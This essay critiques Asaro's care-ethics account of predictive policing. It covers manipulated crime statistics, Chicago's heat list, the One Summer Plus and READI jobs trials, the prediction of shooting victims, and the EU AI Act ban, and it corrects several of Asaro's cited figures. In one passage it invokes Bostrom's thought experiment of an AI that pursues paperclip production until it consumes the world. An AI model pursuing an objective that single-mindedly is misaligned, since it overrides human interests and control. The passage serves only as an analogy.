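Asaro applies the Ethics of Care to three stages of building a system: its data, its model and its use. His main example for data is CompStat, short for comparative statistics, the New York police's system of management using crime figures. He dates it to 1995, while Treves, in *Compstat NYPD and Mad Data*, says it was first used in 1994, under Police Commissioner William Bratton. Precinct commanders could choose their own tactics, but their superiors used up-to-date figures to hold them strictly to account for the results. This gave commanders a reason to want lower figures, whether or not crime fell.

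In a 2010 book, John Eterno and Eli Silverman argued that pressure from police leaders led precincts across New York to record crimes as less serious than they were. The police commissioner ordered an independent review, which found serious, systemic errors in the records but no evidence that pressure from above had caused them. Asaro notes that the reviewers did not investigate that point exhaustively. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford discuss the same practice in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), calling it "juked stats", a term they take from the television series *The Wire*.

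Asaro concludes that designers should distrust any dataset until they know what political, economic or social pressures shaped it. His example also weakens a common defence of predictive policing, that software such as PredPol avoids the feedback loop because it uses crimes reported by victims. A police officer classifies each victim's report before it reaches the software. If officers classify crimes to suit their commander, the data can be wrong even when every victim reports the crime.

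### The stolen bicycle

Asaro's second stage, the model, also concerns classification. The model is the set of categories a system uses to represent the world. Under New York law, theft is generally petty larceny if the property is worth less than $1,000 and a felony if it is worth more. Suppose a thief takes a used bicycle that cost slightly more than $1,000 when new. It would probably sell for less today, but an auction and a bicycle dealer might value it differently, and a police officer taking a report can't arrange either valuation, so the officer has to estimate. Police, prosecutors and judges may also consider other things when they decide how serious the theft was. Once they have chosen a category, the database records only that category and not the judgement behind it.

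The effect on predictions could be large. Imagine that thieves take 40 such bicycles in each of two precincts. Officers in the first precinct use the purchase price and record 40 felonies, while officers in the second use the resale price and record none. Software trained on felony records would send patrols to the first precinct, although the thefts were identical. More data of the same kind would only increase the statistical confidence in this mistaken prediction.

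A designer could reduce this problem by storing the estimated value and the officer's basis for it alongside the category. Asaro leaves a general method to further research. He wants computer science courses to teach students how to criticise a dataset, and he wants design teams to include social scientists and people who know police work.

### Responsibility for how police use a system

Asaro argues that data scientists and engineers share responsibility for how officers use their output. The officers who used the SSL lacked training and guidance, and many misunderstood what it measured. He calls this, at the least, "a sort of negligence and failure to warn" on the designers' part. Users don't need to understand the mathematics, but they must know what a system can and can't do, how reliable it is and what it leaves out.

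The argument is strongest where designers can foresee the use. The manufacturer of the bomb-disposal robot in Dallas could hardly have expected police to kill somebody with it, but anyone who gives a police department a ranked list of people can expect officers to watch, question and arrest them. A warning, however, helps only if the department passes it on, and designers have little control over that. Asaro's principle would be stronger if designers wrote permitted uses into their contracts, or refused to deliver a list until the police had decided how to use it.

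### Would perfect enforcement be just?

Designers of threat models want them to be accurate and efficient. Asaro argues that many existing police policies and goals could be dangerous and unjust if police carried them out with complete accuracy. He compares this danger to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips so efficiently that it turns the whole world into them. He says most people would not want to live where the state detected and strictly punished every violation of the law.

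He could be right partly because better detection raises the average penalty per offence. Suppose a speeding fine is $100 and police catch one speeding driver in a hundred. Each offence then costs a driver $1 on average. With perfect detection it costs $100, and somebody who speeds on the way to work and back owes $200 a day, even though legislators haven't raised the fine.

But legislators could cut the fine to $1, and Asaro accepts that perfect enforcement would at least require rethinking many laws and punishments. Imperfect enforcement also harms people. When police enforce drug laws in some neighbourhoods and ignore the same conduct in others, as the Oakland figures suggest they do, the leniency mostly benefits people who are already better off. Enforcing a bad law against everybody might be the quickest way to get it repealed. Asaro's claim therefore holds for present laws and penalties,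 and he doesn't take it further than that, but it doesn't show that efficiency is bad in itself.

### Does care tell police what is right?

Asaro reports a standard criticism of care ethics as a general theory, that it addresses what is best to do in the circumstances but not what is right. He replies that it has still proved illuminating in education and healthcare. He expects it to suit policing too, because police, like teachers and nurses, serve a community with limited resources.

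This reply defends the usefulness of care ethics but does not answer the criticism. Asaro partly answers it elsewhere in the article, where he says that people have rights and deserve respect whether or not they are on a list. Those rights limit what police may do for the sake of a good outcome. However, they do not come from the idea of care, and he would still need to say which right takes priority when two conflict.

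The comparison with nurses and teachers also has limits. A nurse rarely has to harm one patient to save another, but police officers sometimes have to use force on one person to protect another. Suppose the police learn that a nineteen-year-old means to shoot the man he blames for his brother's death. Both men are at risk and need care. A summer job would come too late, warning the intended victim might lead him to shoot first, and an arrest could ruin the young man's prospects.

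Asaro's definition doesn't rank the two men's needs. On the most plausible reading, police should protect the intended victim by the least harmful means that will work, and they still owe something to the young man afterwards. That is sensible, but the ordinary rules of necessity and proportion already require most of it. Care adds more earlier, when helping the young man would also have protected his target. Even then, a city with 700 jobs has to choose between likely victims and likely perpetrators, and the instruction to care for everybody doesn't settle who comes first.

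### Purves: unbiased but unfair

Duncan Purves, a philosopher at the University of Florida, offers a principle that Asaro lacks. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, he finds the common objection that predictive policing uses biased data inconclusive. Some systems use victims' reports instead of arrests, and they may send too few police to areas where Black residents report less crime.

Purves then argues that even accurate predictions can be unfair. If more crime occurs in Black neighbourhoods, accurate software sends more patrols there, and innocent residents face more mistaken stops, searches and arrests for the sake of everyone's security. Defenders of profiling reply that the same residents gain most from lower crime. Purves answers with the philosopher Jonathan Parry's principle that if I validly refuse to be defended, my rescuer can't use the benefit to me to justify harming others.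 So in policing, only the benefits to residents who have not validly refused protection can justify the burdens on innocent people.

In an invented neighbourhood of 100 people, extra patrols bring each resident one unit of benefit and do a total of 40 units of harm to innocent residents. If 19 people refuse, their benefits don't count, which leaves 81 units, about twice the harm. If 70 refuse, only 30 units count, and the patrols are unfair even though they do more good than harm overall.

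A refusal must also be reasonable. Purves thinks many Black Americans have good reasons to refuse, including a history of police mistreatment and their duty to protect their children from police violence. But he also cites a Gallup poll in which 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. That suggests most might consent, although Gallup asked about police presence in general, and Purves knows of no survey about predictive policing. His principle also leaves the 19 outvoted residents with patrols they can't decline, whereas applying to One Summer Plus was voluntary.

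His practical advice is close to Asaro's. He wants police to involve residents in decisions and to prefer responses that tackle the causes of crime without more patrols. In Atlantic City, for example, civic groups and the city government used crime forecasts to choose places for security improvements. Police also increased their presence there, so the 36% fall in crime that followed can't be credited to the improvements alone.

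Other researchers still concentrate on the software. Cal Poly's *Recent Funded Projects* lists a December 2025 paper in *Criminal Justice Ethics* on a technique for removing bias from patrol software. *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* (Ciston, Mann and colleagues, 2025) examines the code. Better code could address some complaints about bias and secrecy, but Asaro's question about what police do with the results would remain.

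### Susser: who should hold the list?

Susser objects to police acting against particular people before they have done anything suspicious. He accepts that everyone generalises and that police can't avoid it, but he argues that a list like the SSL uses people's history as a stand-in for criminality. Because they can't change their past, nothing they do now can free them from suspicion, and they lose the presumption of innocence in its moral sense.

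He then argues that either the police are sure how somebody will behave, and so treat that person as a machine, or they admit they may be wrong and sacrifice the person's interests to other people's. The first objection has little force against a system that gives probabilities, since a 10% risk leaves plenty of room for choice. The second is stronger, but it depends on what the police do, because somebody who gets an unnecessary job offer has not lost anything.

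Susser's solution is to give predictive tools to social workers, counsellors or job placement officers. Police have to put public safety first, so they see a high score as a sign of danger, whereas a social worker would see someone who needs help. Mistakes would also have different consequences. If only one in ten of the 1,400 high-risk people on Chicago's list would ever have shot anybody, police who treated them all as gunmen would wrong 1,260 people. An agency that offered them all jobs would spend public money on 1,260 people who were never going to shoot anyone, though many of them might need the work.

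This is a more radical proposal than asking police to care, and it deals better with the conflict between helping a suspect and protecting the public, because different people would do the two jobs. Susser admits that it would bring other problems. One follows from his account of how police already use data from other public bodies, so that any contact with the state may bring a person to their attention. Officers on patrol could end up using a list compiled to offer people jobs, unless the law prevented it.

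## 2019 to 2026: what trials and lawmakers have shown about the argument

Asaro cited measured results to support his contrast between the two Chicago projects. He wrote that the heat list had been "proven to have no effect on violent crime", and that young people who took part in One Summer Plus had 51% fewer violence-related arrests than those who did not. Both claims are based on serious studies, but he overstated the first and misreported some of the findings on the second.

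### What RAND found about the heat list

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of the list, which named 426 people in March 2013, for the research organisation RAND. Asaro says early versions used about 48 factors, but this one used two: how many of a person's fellow arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many victims were one link further away.

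The police would not assign people to the list at random, so the evaluators built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with at least one such link. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests and other respects. After weighting, the group provided about as much information as 273 equally weighted people would.

Over the following year, people on the list were not significantly more or less likely than the matched group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This difference was statistically significant and was based on the arrests of nine people from the list and five from the matched group.

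"Proven to have no effect" is therefore too strong. The best estimate was a 20% fall in the odds of becoming a shooting victim, but the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 63% to a rise of about 75%. A study this small could have missed a large benefit or a large harm. CEBCP's evidence database *Individuals* more carefully labels the study "No evidence of effect".

The citywide test could not have proved much either. There were about four fewer homicides a month after the list appeared, but Saunders and colleagues found similar falls when they ran the test as if the list had started several months earlier, so the decline was already under way. Only three of the year's 405 homicide victims were on the list, so even saving all three would have made no detectable difference to the city's figures.

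The evaluators also had little to test, because district commanders received no specific instructions on what to do with the names. The evaluators attended 48 presentations at police management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to contact the people on it, and officers recorded more encounters with them. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether this counted as a prevention strategy, and they could not tell whether the idea was bad or the police had never really tried it.

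The extra arrests fit Asaro's account better than the null result does. Police told the evaluators that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. Saunders and colleagues think this is a more likely explanation for the arrests than the list causing more shootings, though they had no shooting date for four of the nine arrests. If they are right, the extra arrests came from police using a list of likely homicide victims to find suspects.

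### How Chicago ended the list

The Chicago Police Department told the city's inspector general in August 2019 that it planned to stop using its risk models, and it did so on 1 November. Federal grants of $3.8 million had paid for the work, but the grant period ended in September, and the department had no plan to continue without the money. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) gives no sign that the department had changed its mind about the ethics of the models.

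Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. Asaro criticised version five, which listed more than 398,000 people, but the study he relied on tested a much smaller list made by a different method.

The advisory also clears up a contradiction in his article about whether the list included people without arrests. The software scored everyone arrested in the previous four years and nobody else, so a person arrested for a driving offence could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests had none.

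The inspector general's findings on how police used the scores are at least as damning as Asaro's. Every sworn officer could look up the scores. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for 16.3%. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. People who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if they had never been convicted of a crime.

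But the department also used the scores to choose people for visits meant to connect them with social services, and the county sheriff used them for a voluntary programme in conflict resolution and anger management. Prosecutors and police could use the same scores to pick out repeat offenders for tougher treatment, so a person with a high score had no way of knowing whether to expect that or an offer of help.

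### Where the 51% and 43% come from

The evidence for One Summer Plus is much stronger, because a lottery decided who got a place. *Summer jobs reduce violence among disadvantaged youth* (Heller, 2014) followed 1,634 applicants, 730 of whom were offered a place. Over 16 months, those offered a place had 5.1 violent-crime arrests per 100 people, 43% fewer than the 9.1 per 100 among the other applicants. Arrests for other kinds of crime did not differ significantly between the two groups.

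Asaro gives 51% as the result and, in a footnote, attributes 43% to later research, but both figures come from the same trial. Heller reported the 51% in an article for LSE (2013), when she had data for only nine months after the programme began. The 51% is an estimate of the effect on the young people who took the jobs. The 43% covers everybody who was offered a job, including the quarter who never took part, so it understates the effect on those who did. It is still the better figure to quote, because it has the longer follow-up and compares the groups as the lottery formed them.

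Asaro was right that the programme did more than keep teenagers busy, since about nine-tenths of the reduction in arrests came after the jobs had ended. He was less careful about the reason, saying that much of the change was attributed to better impulse control, learned at work and in training sessions. Heller tested the sessions by giving them to half the participants in place of ten of their 25 weekly hours of work, and arrests fell by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. She thinks improved self-control may explain why only violent crime fell, but her experiment could not separate its effect from those of the wages or the adult mentor each participant had.

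### Did participants find work afterwards?

Asaro also wrote that participants were "much more likely to seek and get jobs" after the programme. Davis and Heller (2018), in *Rethinking the Benefits of Youth Employment Programs*, used state payroll records and found no average improvement in employment, apart from some continued work with the organisations that ran the programme. The records leave out informal work, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise of up to 22% in first-year employment with other employers. One subgroup, which was younger, more often in school and less likely to have an arrest record, did seem to benefit. So the claim does not hold for participants in general. Davis and Heller's manuscript had been in circulation for a year when Asaro's article appeared.

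Davis and Heller's follow-up confirmed the result that mattered most to Asaro's argument, a fall in violent-crime arrests. It added a second trial, from 2013, with 5,216 young men, 47% of whom had an arrest record. Violent-crime arrests among participants fell by 33% in the first year, compared with 42% in the first trial when measured the same way. Few social programmes have repeated their results in a second trial with a group that was harder to help.

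Violent-crime arrests fell only in the first year, however, and property-crime arrests rose by 5.8 per 100 participants over two to three years. The increase is borderline statistically significant, and Davis and Heller treat it cautiously. One possible explanation they give is that young people who travel to richer areas for work find more to steal there. In the version published in 2020, they still conclude that the programme reduced violence without improving employment or schooling.

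### Why the two projects cannot settle the argument

The two projects differed in too many ways for their results to show which difference mattered. The RAND evaluation adds another difference, that One Summer Plus had a clear plan while Chicago's police had hardly any idea what to do with their list.

The two groups also had different arrest histories. People on the 2013 list had an average of about 19 previous arrests, while only one in five applicants for the summer jobs had ever been arrested. A summer job might do little for someone with 19 arrests, and nobody offered summer jobs to the people on the list.

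One Summer Plus also relied on prediction more than Asaro supposed. He presumed that the organisers had picked its 13 schools using income data and the locations of past violence. According to Davis and Heller, they picked the schools with the most young people at risk of involvement in violence, whom a separate research partner had identified. The city therefore used estimates of risk to decide where to offer jobs.

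A fair test of Asaro's argument would randomly assign people from one high-risk list to get a police visit, a job offer or neither. None of the studies covered here did that. The closest is a later Chicago trial, which in effect tried an idea he had mentioned in passing, that police could have used the heat list to recruit for the jobs programme.

### READI Chicago: a list that leads to a job

READI Chicago offered men at very high risk of gun violence an 18-month subsidised job and paid sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men. An algorithm identified some of the men, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred others, and staff at prisons and the local jail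 referred the rest. A lottery then determined who received an offer.

These men resembled the people on the heat list far more than the summer-job applicants did. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023), 98% had an arrest record, with an average of 17 arrests, and 35% had survived a shooting. Even so, 55% of those who received an offer turned up for at least one day.

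Before looking at any results, the researchers committed to judging READI by an index with three equal parts: shootings and homicides in which the men were victims, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. After 20 months, the index was slightly better for participants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The parts of the index moved in different directions. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, or 2.2 per 100 participants. The men were victims 12% less often, and arrests for other serious violence rose by 11%, but either change could easily be chance. The 65% fall looks significant on its own, but not after the researchers adjusted for testing three outcomes, which raised the p-value to 0.13. Without an adjustment, three independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

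Results were much better for the men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimisations by 43%, and both remained significant after the correction. The biggest declines were among referred men whom the algorithm had also rated as high-risk, which led Bhatt and colleagues to suggest that human and algorithmic selection may work better together. These are subgroup results from a trial that the pandemic disrupted, and they need repeating before a city relies on them. Outreach workers may, for instance, have picked men who were ready to change.

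The researchers estimate that READI's benefits were between four and 20 times its costs. The range is wide mainly because it depends on what price one puts on a shooting. Their figures imply a cost of about $45,000 per participant, against about $3,000 for One Summer Plus, so a city that offers READI has a much stronger reason to be selective. Asaro's point that a jobs programme can do without a detailed ranking is hard to sustain unless the programme is cheap.

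The heat list mixed likely victims with likely shooters. This matters less in READI, because a job with therapy is a reasonable offer to either group.

### Predicting who will be shot

A model can also predict victims alone. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues trained a model on Chicago police records of arrests and victimisation for almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people it placed at highest risk, almost 17% were shot within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

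This is impressive for so rare an event, but about 415 of the 500 people were not shot. A service that halved the risk would spare about 42 people a gunshot wound, and the other 458 would receive help they may or may not have needed. In an earlier version of the paper, Heller and colleagues calculated that such a service would be worth up to $190,900 per person. They saw legal, ethical and practical barriers to using the predictions for law enforcement, and proposed using them to direct social services instead.

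Their model did not, on average, exaggerate the risk for groups that have more contact with police, and the predicted victims had almost the same demographic make-up as the actual victims. Because a shooting leaves a wounded person, police records of shootings depend little on where officers patrol. This weakens the feedback loop from biased data that Asaro feared in 2016.

### What governments have restricted

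The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate somebody. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

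The ban is narrow. It does not cover software like PredPol that scores places, or models that predict only who will become a victim. Because the ban includes the word "solely", police can also argue that it does not apply when an officer's judgement or other evidence played a part. A list like Chicago's, which scored people from their records, comes close to what the ban describes, though lawyers could dispute whether past arrests count as objective facts about a crime.

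As worded, the European rule also restricts the tool regardless of what is done in response to a prediction, whereas Asaro argued that the response matters most. An algorithm that estimated who was likely to shoot somebody, so that an outreach worker could offer him a job, might be as unlawful as one that sent a patrol car.

American restrictions have often been local. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020. The British government, by contrast, announced £4 million in August 2025 for early work on an AI-assisted map of where crime is likely to occur in England and Wales, planned to be running by 2030. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, the kind of sharing that worried Susser.

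The Chicago Office of Inspector General's advice comes closest to what Asaro asked for. The office told any police department considering such a model to write down what the scores are for, train the people who use them, limit access to those who need it, and keep checking whether the programme works. It also said that anyone planning an intervention should consider whether a score indicates a likely victim, a likely offender or both. Chicago received this advice almost three months after it switched its models off, and no other city is obliged to follow it.
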